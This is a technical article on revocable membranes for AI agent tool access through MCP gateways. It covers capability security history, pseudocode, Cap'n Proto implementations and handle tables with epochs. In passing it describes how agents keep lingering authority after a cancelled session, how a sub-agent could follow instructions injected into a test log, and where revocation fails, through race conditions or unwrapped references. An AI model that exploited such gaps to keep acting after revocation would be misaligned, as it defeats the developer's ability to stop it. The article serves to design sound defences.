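# Revocable Membranes for AI Agent Tool Access

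## What problem would a revocable membrane solve for an AI agent's tools?

A revocable membrane is a layer of software between a program and the resources it uses. It wraps every reference that passes through it, and a single switch disables all the wrapped references together. The idea belongs to capability security, a line of research on access control that goes back to the 1960s. Membranes address the need to give a program access to something and be sure of being able to take it away later. That need is more pressing with AI agents, because an agent collects references to files, jobs and accounts as it works, and many of them can stay usable after the work has stopped.

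### Agents, tools and gateways

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent can also start sub-agents, which run their own loops on parts of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes coding agents that work with repositories, tests, shells, package managers and network clients, and notes that they often start with more authority than the task needs.

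Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, and it runs one or more clients. Each client exchanges messages with a server, which offers tools such as operations on a code repository. A gateway is software between the agent and its tools, and all tool calls are meant to pass through it. An MCP proxy is one kind of gateway. It acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real servers. The proxy is the natural place for a membrane because both requests and results pass through it.

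The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so there is no longer a protocol session to close. A server that needs to keep state between calls now creates a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. For slow work, a server may answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports. These handles do not depend on any connection staying open, so for revocation, a session has to mean one bounded run of an agent, with its sub-agents, under one grant of authority, rather than a single connection.

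### Names, permissions and capabilities

Most computer systems decide who may use a resource by means of an access control list, stored with the resource, of the accounts that may use it and how. A program names a file, and the system checks the account that the program runs under. Authority of this kind is ambient: the program exercises it without selecting it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell hands the copying program two strings. To open whatever files the strings name, `cp` needs the user's authority over every file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files itself and passes `cat` two open file descriptors, and those are all the authority the job takes. (On an ordinary Unix machine `cat` runs with the user's full authority anyway. It just has no need of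 it.)

A program can become a confused deputy when it uses authority from one party to act on resource names supplied by another. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) retells the standard example. A compiler has permission to write to a file called BILL so that it can record billing information. A user asks for debugging output and names BILL as the output file, and the compiler uses its permission to overwrite the billing records. A tool gateway is in the same position if it holds credentials for a dozen servers and acts on whatever names an agent sends. The agent may well have picked up a name from an issue report that an attacker wrote.

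A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Unix file descriptors are close to this. If the user had needed a capability to name BILL, the trick would have failed, because the user did not hold one. (The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification uses "capability" for something unrelated, the features that a client or server declares it supports.) An agent usually has a handle, which is any reference to a tool or resource, often just a string. A handle counts as a capability only if nobody can forge or bypass it.

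Capabilities make attenuation easy. A holder can pass on authority in a narrower form, such as access to one branch of a repository instead of all of it. Revocation, which makes authority unusable after someone has granted it, takes more work.

### A cancelled session

Suppose a developer asks a coordinator agent to repair a fault and release the fix. The coordinator receives three tools: a repository, a mail account and a deployment service. It uses the repository tool to open a branch (a separate line of changes to the code), and the repository server returns a branch handle. The coordinator passes the handle to a testing sub-agent, which has its own connection to the server. The sub-agent uses the branch handle to start a 20-minute test job and receives a job handle. While the job is running, the developer cancels the session, and the gateway disables the coordinator's three original tools.

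| Obtained during the session | After the gateway disables only the three original tools |
|---|---|
| Opening branches, sending mail, deploying | Stops |
| Branch handle, in the hands of both agents | Still reads the branch and commits changes to it |
| Starting further test jobs from the branch | Still works, and each start returns a new job handle |
| Job handle | Still fetches logs and results |
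| The test job itself | Runs on to the end of its 20 minutes |

The sub-agent's own loop may be running too, since stopping the coordinator does not by itself stop the sub-agent. The table holds only if the branch handle works without the coordinator's own repository tool. If the handle worked only as an argument to that tool, disabling the tool would disable the handle as well. But then the sub-agent would have to go back to the coordinator to use the handle, which was handed over so that the sub-agent could work alone.

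The remaining item in the table is lingering authority, Santos-Grueiro's term for a temporary capability that stays exposed after the episode that justified it has ended. In the paper's example, an agent adding a timeout setting needs a second source file for one step. Under a fixed allowlist, the agent can still reach that file for the rest of the run. PORTICO, the paper's monitor, withdraws access once the tests pass.

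Authority that outlasts a cancelled task can do harm even without malice. For example, a sub-agent may keep committing to the task's branch because the coordinator asked it to. If a test log contains an attacker's instructions, the sub-agent still has the authority to follow them while the developer believes everything has stopped.

If the agents run under the developer's own account, the developer cannot remove them from the access control lists separately, because the lists treat the coordinator, the sub-agent and the developer as the same user. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-list system that let individual processes be separate subjects. They explained that the lists need a fairly stable set of names, while processes come and go. Creating a new account for each session would partly solve this, but it would require registering each account with every server and removing it afterwards.

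Deleting the branch would invalidate the branch handle, but it would also destroy the work. Redell's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), discusses a milder remedy in which the owner of an object changes its internal identifier, invalidating every outstanding reference to it. The problem is that this revokes everyone's access. Someone may have been granted access to the same object by two sources, and withdrawing one grant should leave the other intact. Similarly, a colleague of the developer who obtained access to the branch separately should still be able to use it after the agents cannot.

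### From caretaker to membrane

A caretaker is a more selective tool. It forwards calls to one object and can be switched off. Miller and colleagues build it from two parts. In the example, the gateway gives the coordinator a forwarder, F, instead of the repository itself. F passes calls to a second part, R, which the gateway controls and which passes them on to the repository. To revoke access, the gateway makes R drop its pointer to the repository. The coordinator still has F, but calls to F no longer reach the repository. If the coordinator has passed F to a sub-agent, and that sub-agent has passed it to another, they lose access too, because they all hold the same forwarder. The gateway doesn't need to know who they are.

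Separate caretakers for the repository, the mail account and the deployment service produce the result in the table. The repository's caretaker forwards the request to open a branch and returns the answer, which contains a direct reference to the branch. Calls on the branch don't go through F or R, so switching off R doesn't stop them. Nor does it stop calls on the job handle, which came from a call on the branch and so didn't pass through a caretaker either.

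Miller and Shapiro note in a footnote that the simple caretaker relies on the assumption that the object it guards does not give clients direct access to itself. A repository that returns a usable branch gives direct access to part of itself, so revoking the caretaker does not cut off access to that branch. Agents' tools routinely return such objects by design.

The gateway's operator could write a fourth caretaker for branches and a fifth for jobs, but this would work only if the operator had foreseen every kind of reference that every tool might return and had wired all the switches together. A membrane puts a caretaker around each reference that crosses it, in either direction, and one switch controls the whole set. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) recommends a membrane when the guarded object cannot be relied on to keep itself private. In the example, the coordinator gets a wrapped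 branch handle and passes it to the sub-agent. The sub-agent's request to start the tests goes through the wrapper, so the job handle comes back wrapped too. One switch then disables the three tools, the branch handle and the job handle.

The test job would still be running on its machine, because revoking the handle to a process does not stop the process. The agents would also retain what they had already read. Miller's code lets plain data through unwrapped on the grounds that it conveys only knowledge, which nobody can revoke.

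### Where the idea comes from

Redell had in mind the "computer utility", a large shared machine whose users would sell and rent programs and data to one another without full trust. Trust changes over time, as when an employee leaves a company or a renter falls behind on payments. In the capability systems of the day, a holder could freely copy a capability and pass it on, so whoever granted a privilege could not take it back.

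Later writers credit Redell with the caretaker, and Miller's thesis calls it "Redell's caretaker pattern". The 1974 text is cooler about it. It presents the caretaker as a standard "escape hatch" in most protection systems and goes on to list its faults. Every access costs an extra call. The recipient gets a different type of object from the one expected, unless the system allows the caretaker to pass for the original. And a caretaker is only a framework, since somebody still has to decide what it should let through. (The complaint about types hardly touches an MCP proxy, which can offer the same tool interface as the server behind it.)

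Redell instead argued for building chains of indirection into the system itself. Each party that passes on a capability inserts a link between the recipient and the object and keeps control of that link. An access succeeds only if every link in the chain allows the privileges it needs, so any party that added a link can reduce or revoke the access of everyone further along.

Almost thirty years later, in January 2003, Mark Miller described the membrane in a message to the mailing list for E, a programming language built on capabilities. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, summarized the proposal as a boundary between two groups of objects that automatically wraps the capabilities passing between them, so that one group can offer the other only revocable authority. They reported that no detailed design or implementation was yet available.

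The membrane that Jaradin and colleagues propose is a different construct, an execution context with a set of values that code running inside it may use. The code can name a value outside the set but can do nothing with it. This separates naming from permission again, and they concede that confused deputies can return as a result, a problem that wrapping avoids. A 2016 post to the mailing list of Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed storage project, lists their 2005 paper as the earliest on membranes that its author could find. That is fair as a history of the term, though misleading about the revocable design. Miller published code for the revocable kind in 2006, a short function in E, and warned that it had the right security properties but was not yet practically efficient.

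### The dispute over irrevocable capabilities

For much of this time, many computer scientists believed that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this the Irrevocability Myth. For example, they quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in a 2001 paper that unforgeable references make a system where "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The claim has some basis, because once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource, and the capability alone is enough to gain access.

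*Capability Myths Demolished* accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. After revocation the coordinator still has F, but F no longer gives it access to the repository. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, from authority, which covers the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. The coordinator only ever had permission to use F, not the repository, so revocation took away no permission. It did take away the coordinator's authority to change the code, which is what a developer who cancels a session cares about.

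The distinction complicates auditing. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 to give a security officer a list of every subject with permission to access a compromised object. As Miller and Shapiro point out, the list would omit anyone who reached the object through a caretaker. Similarly, the records of a repository server behind a gateway may show only the gateway's account, both before and after the revocation. To find out which agents could have changed the branch, an investigator would need the gateway's records.

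The claim that capabilities cannot be revoked is true in one model, and MCP comes uncomfortably close to it. In this model, capabilities are like physical keys that anyone can copy for anyone else, and resources are like locks. Because a resource cannot hold keys of its own, nobody can build a forwarder to stand between a key and its lock. A branch handle that a server creates and an agent passes around as a string looks much like such a key. The agent can write it into a file, an email or a sub-agent's instructions, and if the server accepts it from whoever presents it, a switch at the gateway is useless.

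A gateway can keep the server's real handle to itself and give the agent a substitute that works only through the gateway. The agent can copy the substitute, but every copy still depends on the gateway, so disabling the substitute there cuts off the agent's access, provided that the agent has no other route to the server.

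## How does a membrane cut off everything obtained through it?

A membrane can disable every handle at once because all its forwarders check one shared flag and wrap any reference before passing it on.

### The algorithm

The membrane divides the objects in a system into two sides. In the cancelled session, the repository, the mail account and the deployment service are inside, along with the branches and jobs they create. The coordinator and the testing sub-agent are outside. A reference can move between the sides only in a call's arguments, result or error. The membrane applies one function, here called `cross`, to all three.

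```
make_membrane(tools):
    revoked = false

    wrap(ref):                  # ref is leaving the side it lives on
        create a forwarder f, with f.target = ref
        when f receives call(method, args):
            if revoked: fail with "revoked"
            outcome = ref.call(method, cross(args))
            return or raise cross(outcome)
        return f

    unwrap(f):                  # f is going back to its target's side
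        return f.target

    cross(x):                   # runs on everything that passes, either way
        if x is plain data:                     return x
        if x is a list, record or error:        return a copy, with cross()

applied to each part
        if x is a promise:                      return a promise for

cross(its outcome)
        if x is a forwarder of this membrane:   return unwrap(x)
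        otherwise:                              return wrap(x)

    revoke():
        revoked = true

    return cross(tools), revoke
```

The gateway gives the coordinator the wrapped tools and keeps `revoke` for itself. Only the membrane can read a forwarder's `target`.

Because `cross` processes lists and records part by part, it also wraps a branch handle inside a page of search results. Errors need the same treatment, since a server might report that a branch is locked and attach a handle to the job that locked it. For a promise, which is a placeholder for a result that has not arrived yet, the membrane substitutes its own promise and applies `cross` when the result arrives. A callback is a function that one side gives the other to call later, and the last line of `cross` wraps it like any other reference.

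A membrane also needs to unwrap objects. ezyang's *What is a membrane?* explains that a wrapped object returning to its own side should arrive as the original, not inside a second wrapper. If the coordinator asks the repository to open a review of the branch, it sends its only handle to the branch, which is a forwarder. The repository server needs to receive the original branch, or it may be unable to match the argument to anything it stores.

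The pseudocode makes a new forwarder each time an object crosses the membrane, so an agent that fetches the same branch twice gets two handles that compare as unequal. If the handles must match, an implementation can keep a table that maps each object to its forwarder, though the table takes memory.

Miller thanks Marc Stiegler for the membrane example in his 2006 thesis, but the idea is older. In a comment under ezyang's post, Miller wrote that he coined the term but that the idea came from KeySAFE, a security design for the KeyKOS operating system that dates from 1989 or earlier.

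### The cancelled session, call by call

In the table below, W(branch) stands for the forwarder whose target is the real branch. The sub-agent also supplies a callback, `notify`, that the test job can use to report progress.

| Step | What the membrane does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator calls `open_branch` on W(repository) | Forwards the call and wraps the branch in the result | Coordinator holds W(branch) |
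| Coordinator sends W(branch) to the sub-agent | Nothing, since both agents are outside | Both agents hold W(branch) |
| Sub-agent calls `start_tests(notify)` on W(branch) | Wraps `notify` on the way in and the job on the way out | The job holds W(notify), and the sub-agent holds W(job) |
| Coordinator calls `open_review(W(branch))` on W(repository) | Unwraps the argument | The server opens a review of its own branch |
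| The job calls W(notify) with "half done" | Forwards the call outwards | The sub-agent receives the message |
| **Gateway calls `revoke()`** | **Sets the flag** | |
| Coordinator calls `open_branch` on W(repository) | Refuses | No new branch |
| Sub-agent calls `commit` or `start_tests` on W(branch) | Refuses | No change to the code and no new job handle |
| Sub-agent calls `logs` on W(job) | Refuses | No logs |
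| The job finishes and calls W(notify) | Refuses | The sub-agent receives nothing |

The review stays open after the revocation, because the server holds the real branch and no longer needs the membrane to reach it.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that after revocation, no reference obtained only through the membrane can carry a call across it.

Stefan and Mitchell's *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* lists the ways an object can come to hold a capability: it may have the capability from the start, create the new object itself, get the capability from its own creator, or receive it in a message. At the start of the session, the only links between the two sides are the forwarders for the three tools, so any further link has to arrive in a message over an existing one. The forwarder that carries the message runs `cross` on its contents, so the recipient gets plain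 data, another forwarder with the same flag, or an object from its own side. Any handle to an object on the other side is therefore a forwarder that checks the flag, however many calls it took to obtain.

This argument holds only if every reference passes through `cross`. A single unwrapped result gives the sub-agent access to everything reachable from it, even after revocation. Suppose the operator writes a special handler for `start_tests` to log each test job, and the handler returns the server's job handle unwrapped. Once access is revoked, the sub-agent can still use the handle to fetch the job's logs. If the job also has a method that returns the branch under test, the sub-agent can call it and receive the real branch, because no forwarder wraps the result. It can then commit code again.

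An unwrapped argument is just as dangerous. If `notify` goes in unwrapped, the job has a direct link to the sub-agent and can send it real references even after the revocation. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* says to wrap what the outside party sends in because an object inside could otherwise pass out a direct capability to itself.

The word "only" in the guarantee also matters, because revoking the membrane leaves any other route to the same resource open. If a colleague has separately given the sub-agent a direct handle to the same branch, that handle still works. This is the right result if the colleague meant to give independent access, but not if the second route is a repository password that someone left in the sub-agent's shell, and the membrane cannot distinguish the two cases. Even a text file can be a second route. Capabilities in Tahoe-LAFS are strings, and Stefan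 and Mitchell showed that a user with read-only access to a directory could read a file in it that contained the read-write capability.

### Membranes in Cap'n Proto and Haskell

Cap'n Proto is a remote procedure call system, which lets a program call methods on objects in another process. Its messages can carry capabilities. According to the version 1.0 announcement, people had long relied on the software in production, and Cloudflare was one of its users (Cap'n Proto, 2023). This describes the system as a whole rather than its membranes, but at least one user had membranes in production, as described below.

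A programmer defines a membrane by writing a `MembranePolicy`. According to the comments in the header file by Sandstorm (2015), the company that held the copyright, the policy has one hook for each direction. `inboundCall` runs when something outside calls an object inside, and `outboundCall` runs for calls the other way. Each hook receives the number of the interface, the number of the method and the target object, and it can end in three ways:

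- It returns null. The call goes ahead, and the library wraps every capability in the parameters and results.
- It throws an exception, and the call fails.
- It returns some other capability, and the library redirects the call there.

Redirection is the natural way to write the special handler for `start_tests`, but a programmer can break the membrane by using it incorrectly. The library treats the substitute object as outside the membrane, so it does not wrap the parameters or results of a redirected call, and the programmer has to wrap them by hand. According to the header, the programmer also should not return the target itself as a way to let the call through. The call would then go directly to the object, and any capabilities exchanged in it would not be wrapped.

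Sandstorm strongly recommends that the two hooks allow and refuse the same calls, because otherwise the same call on a promise can fail before the promise resolves and succeed afterwards. Suppose the repository returns a promise to the sub-agent, and the promise later resolves to the sub-agent's own `notify`. Before it resolves, a call on the promise goes into the membrane and back out, passing through both hooks. Afterwards, the call goes directly to `notify` without passing through either hook.

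With these two hooks alone, a policy can revoke access by throwing an exception from both once a flag is set. By 2020 Cap'n Proto had a third hook, `onRevoked`, which returns a promise that the application rejects to revoke the membrane. In the mailing-list thread *Correctly revoking capabilities holding onto resources*, Reeve (2023) worked out that calls on handles obtained before the revocation fail, and anyone who obtains a handle afterwards gets a dummy. Existing calls also fail, but only after a delay, which caused crashes in his production system.

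Reeve also found that an agent session's revocation flag must never change back to "not revoked", a requirement the pseudocode leaves implicit. The existing code replaces the object behind each forwarder with a permanently broken one. Reeve drafted a version in which the library checked the policy for revocation each time, but if the policy ever went back to "not revoked", all the old handles would start working again, so a new session needs a new membrane.

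A Haskell implementation of Cap'n Proto comes closest to the pseudocode. Its function `makeRevocable`, in the *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke* module on Hackage, the public archive of Haskell packages, takes a capability and returns the wrapped capability and an action that revokes it. The code creates a single variable, `isRevoked`, and checks it on every call that crosses the membrane. After revocation, calls in both directions return errors, so the test job could no longer reach `notify` either.

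Hackage's *Capnp.Rpc.Membrane* implements the wrapping. Cap'n Proto keeps the capabilities in a message in a table, separate from the data, so the code can replace each table entry without having to determine whether a string is a reference. Each membrane contains an empty variable used only as an identity. When a wrapped capability comes back, the code compares identities so that one membrane does not remove another's wrappers. Like the C++ version, the Haskell library does not wrap the arguments and results of calls that the policy handles itself.

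### Links between tools

Unwrapping lets an agent create connections that outlast its session. In an example from Sandstorm's header, Bob obtains a capability from Carol through a membrane and then sends it back to her. Carol receives the original, and revoking Bob's access does not affect it. According to the header, most applications want this, since programs often need to recognize their own objects when they come back.

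That is reasonable if Carol is a single service. But a tool gateway may have servers from several vendors behind it. If one membrane surrounds them all, the coordinator can pass W(branch) to the deployment service, which will receive the real branch and keep it after the developer cancels the session. No call crosses the membrane, so the guarantee still holds, but the agent has given one vendor lasting access to another vendor's object. ezyang points out that unwrapping skips the security checks and is acceptable only when everything that can reach the unwrapped object belongs to the same domain, which isn't true of two unrelated vendors.

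A gateway could avoid the problem by putting a separate membrane around each server, with all the membranes reading the same flag. The deployment service would then receive W(W(branch)), which has one forwarder from each membrane, and revocation would disable it along with everything else. The repository would still get its own branch back unwrapped. Cap'n Proto treats two membranes as one if they share a policy object, so a gateway using it would need a separate policy object for each server, all tied to the same revocation promise.

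### Logging users out

The nearest precedent for ending an agent's session comes from a Cap'n Proto game server that Diago (2020) described in *Object capabilities and disposal when trying to log out users*. Players log in, receive an object, and use it to create and join rooms. Diago wanted a command that would let an administrator log everyone out without stopping the server, but the server kept no references to the objects it had handed out, so it could not destroy them.

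Kenton Varda, who created Cap'n Proto, suggested using membranes for this. The server creates a promise and gives every user's membrane a copy of it through `onRevoked`. When the administrator issues the command, the server rejects the promise with a "disconnected" error, which revokes all the membranes, and then creates a new promise for the next people to log in. Diago was unsure when he would have to add and remove wrappers as objects moved around. Varda replied that Diago needed to add the membrane only once, to the object that the login method returns, and never had to remove it by hand.

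The same method would work for a gateway, with the start of the session in place of the login. Each session would need its own promise so that a developer could cancel one without ending the others. Revocation was easier in the game server in that all its handles were real Cap'n Proto capabilities, whereas an agent's handles are often strings.

### What formal analyses found

Researchers have also checked membranes with software that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model. Murray modelled a membrane with one object, Alice, outside it and two objects, Bob and Carol, inside. All three could do anything with the capabilities they held. Murray found that Alice could never get a direct capability to Bob or Carol, either in a single-threaded programming language or in an operating system where processes run at the same time.

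Revocation was less robust. Murray added a separate object that held the flag, and required that the membrane never make another call once the revoker had reported that it was done. This held in the single-threaded language but failed in the operating system. Applied to the cancelled session, the failure goes like this:

1. The sub-agent calls `commit` on W(branch).
2. The forwarder asks the flag object whether access is still allowed, and the answer is yes.
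3. The gateway revokes the session. The flag changes, and the revoker reports success.
4. The forwarder, relying on the earlier answer, sends the commit to the repository.

Stefan and Mitchell found the same race in 2011 with Murϕ, a different model checker, and then reproduced it in a running program. They used the part of the E language that sends messages without waiting for a reply, and ran the target, the forwarder and the object that switches the flag as separate processes. The forwarder still sent messages after the flag was switched off.

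The repaired design moves the flag and the forwarding into one object, called a forwarding gate. The forwarder passes every message to the gate, which checks its own flag and sends the message on in a single step. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version without finding a violation.

A gateway's developers could easily choose the flawed design. For example, several copies of a gateway might look up each session in a shared database before forwarding a call. A revocation could then arrive between the lookup and the call. The Haskell membrane has a similar gap, since its code reads the flag in one transaction and forwards the call after that transaction ends. To follow Stefan and Mitchell's repair, each copy of the gateway would have to hold the flag itself and do nothing else between checking it and sending the call. The revoke command should report success only when every copy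 has confirmed the change.

Their model also revealed a weakness that Murray's had not. The message that turns off access must reach the flag, and an attacker who can delay that message, perhaps by flooding the network, can keep using the handle in the meantime. The forwarding gate doesn't fix this. Stefan and Mitchell propose merging the revoking party with the gate, so that no message has to travel between them. In a tool gateway, the revocation command should at least not wait in the same queue as the agent's own calls.

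Both studies cover only a few objects, and neither models the creation of new ones. Murray's model also leaves out recursive calls, where a membrane receives a second call while it is still handling the first. Callbacks can cause such calls, for example when a server calls W(notify) before `start_tests` has returned.

Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) took a more general approach in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. They developed a logic for proving properties of programs that run alongside untrusted code, and used it to specify the membrane and the caretaker for a language with concurrency. They checked all the results with the Coq proof assistant. The proofs show that untrusted code cannot violate a program's internal rules, provided the program exports only properly wrapped values.

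## How could an MCP gateway hand out only wrapped handles?

To hand out only substitutes, an MCP gateway has to find every real identifier in the servers' messages. In the membrane pseudocode, `cross` can tell a reference from plain data because a capability system gives them different types, but MCP messages are JSON text. When the repository server opens a branch, the result may contain `"branch_id": "br_5521"`, which the protocol treats as a string, like any commit message. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed protocol sessions, confirms that MCP has no handle type and no special way to send a handle.

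### How MCP identifies things

| Item | Identifier | How the client uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A name, unique only within one server | Calls the tool |
| Resource (a file or other data a server offers) | A URI, such as `file:///project/src/main.rs` | Reads it or subscribes to changes |
| Task (slow work in progress) | `taskId`, which the server creates | Asks for its status, answers its questions, cancels it |
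| Call waiting for more input | `requestState`, which the server may supply | Repeats the call |
| A server's own objects, such as branches | Any string or number in a result | Sends it as an ordinary argument |
| Protocol session | None since July 2026 | |

A tool result can link to a resource. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), linked resources may be missing from the server's own resource list, so a gateway can't fill its table from the lists in advance and has to read every result.

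Protocol sessions would have been a poor unit for revocation even if MCP had kept them. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open for as long as the application ran. Revoking a session would have stopped a single call in ChatGPT but every conversation in a typical desktop client. Few servers depended on sessions. A language model classified Alexander's random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP repositories. Of these, 90.0% made no reference to the session ID in their own code, and 0.7% were proxies or gateways that routed requests by it.

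A gateway therefore needs its own way to recognize a session. It can issue an access token for each session, which the agent's software presents with every request. The connection can't identify a session, because clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection, as Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains. Neither can the client name in each request, because the sender supplies it and nobody verifies it. Access tokens work well over HTTP, but local servers that communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the environment instead. Clients are not supposed to start a separate process for each task, so two sessions in one application could easily share a credential.

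Gateways will also have to support the old protocol for a while. The official TypeScript client still starts with the 2025 handshake by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. If a server still issues session IDs, the gateway should hide them from the agent. Alexander notes that the Python library's session manager routed requests by session ID alone, so anyone else with a valid login could take over a session if they learned its ID.

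For servers that authenticate their callers, the *Tools* page states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and advises checking the caller's authorization on every call. Behind a gateway, that check may provide very little protection, because the caller is often the gateway's own account. If two sessions share the account and an agent in one learns the other's branch identifier, the repository server's check will pass for both, and only the gateway can tell the two sessions apart.

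Task IDs have even less protection. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* permits servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens for stored state, and advises clients to save them to disk so they can resume after a crash. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the security firm Mindgard, reports that the proposal for tasks required servers to check on each request that the caller had permission to access the task, but the specification omits this requirement. A server can therefore follow the specification and still let anyone with a task ID read the result, answer questions sent during the task or cancel it. The specification also doesn't tie a task's lifetime to the credential used to create it. Mindgard thinks the permission check was left out by accident and has raised the issue with the maintainers.

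### The handle table

The gateway keeps a table for each session, along with a counter called the epoch. Each row maps a local handle to a real target. It also records the row's epoch, who may use the handle, and which operations they may perform.

In MCP, the repository from the running example is a server with several tools. A call to `commit` on W(branch) becomes a call to the tool `repo.commit`, with the branch handle as an argument. Shortly before the developer cancels, the session is in epoch 7 and its table includes these rows:

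| Local handle | Real target | Holder | Permitted operations | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `repo.open_branch` | Repository server, `open_branch` | Coordinator | Call | 7 |
| `mail.send` | Mail server, `send` | Coordinator | Call | 7 |
| `deploy.release` | Deployment server, `release` | Coordinator | Call | 7 |
| `h_x7Kq…` | Repository server, branch `br_5521` | Both agents | Read, commit, start tests, open review | 7 |
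| `h_m2Vd…` | Repository server, task `786512e2…` | Sub-agent | Get status, subscribe, cancel | 7 |
| `h_t9Rw…` | Repository server, `file:///jobs/88/test.log` | Sub-agent | Read | 7 |

The other repository tools have rows like the first. For each call, the gateway looks up the tool and every handle in the arguments, and refuses the call unless all their epochs match the session's. To revoke the session, the gateway changes the session's epoch from 7 to 8. All the rows stop working at once, without the gateway having to edit or count them. The old rows can stay in the table as a record of what the agents held.

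The counter only increases, so it cannot make old handles valid again. If the developer later gives the same agents a new grant, the gateway can write new rows at epoch 8 while the rows from epoch 7 stay invalid. The agents may well try the old handles, since reopening a saved conversation puts those handles back in the model's context.

The gateway should give a new row the epoch of the call that produced it. Suppose the sub-agent calls `start_tests` just before the revocation and the result arrives just after it. If the gateway gives the new job's row the current epoch, 8, the handle will start working as soon as the developer issues a new grant.

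The handles should be long random strings so that an agent cannot guess one. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits for identifiers that work for whoever holds them. Tool names, however, have to stay readable because the model chooses tools by name and description. An agent could type the name of a tool it was never given, but the gateway would find no row for it.

The operator decides whether the holder column names particular agents. If it does, a handle that leaks to another agent is useless, but the gateway must be notified of every transfer. If any agent with the session's token may use any row, the coordinator can pass a handle to the sub-agent as text without involving the gateway. According to Santos-Grueiro, PORTICO binds its handles more tightly, to a task, an epoch, a resource, a privilege and an effect.

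### Rewriting the messages

When the agent asks for its tools, the gateway fetches each server's list and removes the tools that the session does not include. It also adds a prefix to each name, because two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. Under the July 2026 rules, a tool list may depend on the credential in the request, but not on the connection or on earlier calls. The gateway may therefore give each session a separate list if it derives that list from the session token. List results now also carry caching instructions, according to Model Context Protocol's changelog. The gateway should mark its lists as private, because a shared cache could otherwise serve one session's list to another.

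The gateway must also edit the schemas in the list, which describe the JSON that each tool accepts or returns. For example, GitHub's server identifies pull requests by number. If the output schema requires an integer, a client that validates results will reject a random string in its place, so the gateway must first change the field's type to string.

**Calls.** The gateway then handles each call like this:

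```
call(token, tool, args):
    s = the session that the token belongs to
    t = s.table[tool]
    if t.epoch != s.epoch: fail with "revoked"
    for each argument that the tool's rules mark as a handle:
        h = s.table[argument]
        if h.epoch != s.epoch: fail with "revoked"
        if h.server != t.server: fail with "wrong server"
        if tool is not in h.operations: fail with "not permitted"
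        replace the argument with h.real_id
    result = t.server.call(t.real_name, args)
    return replace_references(result, t.rules, epoch = t.epoch)
```

The call also fails if the row is missing. The gateway forwards calls using its own server credential, which the agent never sees. As with the forwarding gate, the gateway must check the epoch and send the call as one step.

The server check prevents the coordinator from passing one vendor's branch to another vendor's deployment server. Separate membranes would send a wrapped handle instead, but in MCP the deployment server could use that handle only if it were also a client of the gateway, with its own credential. Refusing to pass the branch is simpler, though it rules out workflows in which one vendor's service needs to read another's data.

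HTTP requests now repeat the tool name, and sometimes selected arguments, in headers. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the server must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. The gateway therefore has to rewrite both. Model Context Protocol (2026) promotes these headers as a way for gateways to route and authorize calls without parsing the body, but a membrane still has to parse it because most of the handles are there.

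A server sometimes has to request something from the client before it can finish a call. Körbächer's *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes three such requests: a question for the user, a request to use the client's language model, and a request for the list of directories the client exposes. Servers used to send these while the original call was still open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) now requires servers to put them inside a result, and the client answers by repeating the call.

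This makes the membrane simpler, because the server never holds a reference to the agent and so there is no callback like `notify` to wrap. The server may send a `requestState` string, which the client returns unchanged with its answer. The gateway can keep the real string and give the agent a handle for it. The repeated call is a new request, so the gateway checks the epoch again. If the developer cancels the session while a question is pending, the call cannot resume.

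The list of directories is an exception because it contains addresses on the client's machine, which a server on the same machine may be able to open directly. The gateway can leave directories out of the list, but it cannot make access to them revocable. The July revision deprecated the directory list, along with requests to use the client's model.

If the test job runs as a task, the gateway replaces the task ID with `h_m2Vd…` and translates it back whenever the sub-agent asks about the job. The final result comes inside a later status reply, so the gateway must record that `start_tests` created the task to apply the right rules to the result.

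The sub-agent can also subscribe to updates, which serves the same purpose as `notify`. Each update contains the complete task, including the result once available, so the gateway must treat it like a status reply. Changing the epoch does not close the update stream, so the gateway must either check the epoch before forwarding each update or close the stream when it revokes the session.

**Errors.** The gateway rewrites errors as it does other results. After a revocation, it should return its own error saying that the session is over. Under MCP's guidance, servers should report expired handles clearly so that the model can create new ones. An agent that mistakes a revocation for an expiry will therefore keep trying to create new handles.

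### Recognizing the references in a result

| Kind of reference | Examples | What the gateway needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the protocol | Resource links, task IDs, `requestState` | The MCP specification |
| Identifier in a tool's own data | Branch IDs, pull request numbers | A rule for that tool |
| Usable secret in free text | Signed download links, passwords in logs | A known format, or a guess |

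The gateway can wrap any server's typed references without knowing anything else about the server. If a result embeds a resource's text along with its URI, the gateway replaces the URI and lets the text through as data.

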